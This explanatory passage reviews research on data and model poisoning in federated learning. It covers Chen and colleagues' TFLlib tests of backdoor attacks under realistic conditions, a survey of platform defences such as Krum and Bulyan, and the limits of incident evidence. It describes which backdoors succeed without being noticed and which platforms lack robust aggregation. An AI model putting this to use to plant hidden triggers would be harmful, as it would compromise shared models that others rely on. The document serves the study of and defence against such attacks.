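Deployed systems have few attackers and select workers at random, but their devices and connections also vary. Chen and colleagues built a test framework called TFLlib that includes this variation. In TFLlib, slower devices make fewer passes over their data, and workers with poor connections sometimes fail to deliver an update. Attackers can take part only when the server selects them. They can see one another's updates but not those of honest workers, and they are not allowed to scale up their own.

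Chen and colleagues argue that many published attacks assume that attackers participate more often than random selection would allow. If the server selects ten of 100 workers per round, about 70 of the 100 would have to be malicious for a round to include at least four attackers with 99% probability. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%. This is correct for a single attacker with a 10% chance of selection in each round, but with ten attackers, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one attacker is about 13%.

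Chen and colleagues ran each attack under practical conditions and under ideal ones, in which data was evenly divided, devices were identical and connections were reliable. Their experiments used 100 workers, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious, and the server selected ten workers per round. The tasks covered images, text and tabular data, and the server used FedAvg without a defence. The team averaged each backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training.

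Under ideal conditions, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the task:

- On hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase, which uses rare inputs as triggers, still worked consistently. Three others, including model replacement, had much lower success rates.
- On shopping records, a backdoor whose trigger the attackers split among themselves had a high success rate at one share of malicious workers. But ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed.
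- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

A larger share of malicious workers did not always make an attack more successful. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overestimate the risk from poisoning, but that backdoors remain a real threat.

The restrictions probably explain some of the results. Model replacement depends on scaling, which the attackers were not allowed to use, so its poor performance is unsurprising. Chen and colleagues exclude scaling because it can reduce ordinary accuracy and make an attack easy to notice, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used it without reducing ordinary accuracy. The comparison also changed the data, devices and connections all at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

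The conditions still favoured the attackers in other ways. Even a 1% share of malicious workers is ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning and 100 times their limit for model poisoning. Each worker also had a one-in-ten chance of selection in each round, so it would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds, whereas a phone in a large system will probably take part only once.

The paper reports results for backdoors only. TFLlib also includes label flipping, sign flipping, inner-product manipulation and other untargeted attacks, but Chen and colleagues left out the results for these attacks because they were incomplete. They expect the same practical constraints to apply to them. Random participation should weaken attacks that need many rounds, but the published results do not show how much it weakens label flipping or gradient ascent.

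### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and 11 list no security guarantee against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan.

Six of the 14 platforms, including Google's TensorFlow Federated, are classed only as simulators, so their features are weak evidence of what companies use in their products. Two of the eight classed as suitable for real deployments list a robust rule. An operator can also add its own defence to a platform that has none, or leave a built-in one switched off.

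Shejwalkar and colleagues state that actual products used only the mean, citing published descriptions of systems from Google, Apple, IBM and WeBank. Those descriptions date from 2017 to 2021 and may no longer be accurate.

Privacy protections are more common than defences against poisoning. Every platform in the survey lists at least one, and seven list secure aggregation. An operator that uses secure aggregation cannot run Krum or most detectors in their ordinary form. Chen and colleagues suggest that complexity, heavy computation and the need for extra infrastructure have also discouraged operators from adopting robust rules.

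### Evidence from live systems

Both studies rely on simulations. Records of attacks and faults in live systems would be more direct evidence, but operators could easily miss the attacks that matter most. An operator cannot recognise a small loss of accuracy without a benchmark, and an effective backdoor causes almost no loss. Even an operator that notices a problem may be unable to tell an attack from a fault, and has commercial reasons not to publicise either.

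A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that deployed systems are safe from small or targeted attacks, but better evidence against crude ones. If 0.01% of workers sent enormous updates to a server that selects 50 per round and takes the mean, about one round in 200 would ruin the model. The chance of completing 1,000 rounds without a collapse would be only 0.7%, so an operator who had done so could be fairly confident that no such attack was under way. The same record would not help the operator detect workers that flip labels, because their updates would rarely cause a visible drop in any single round.
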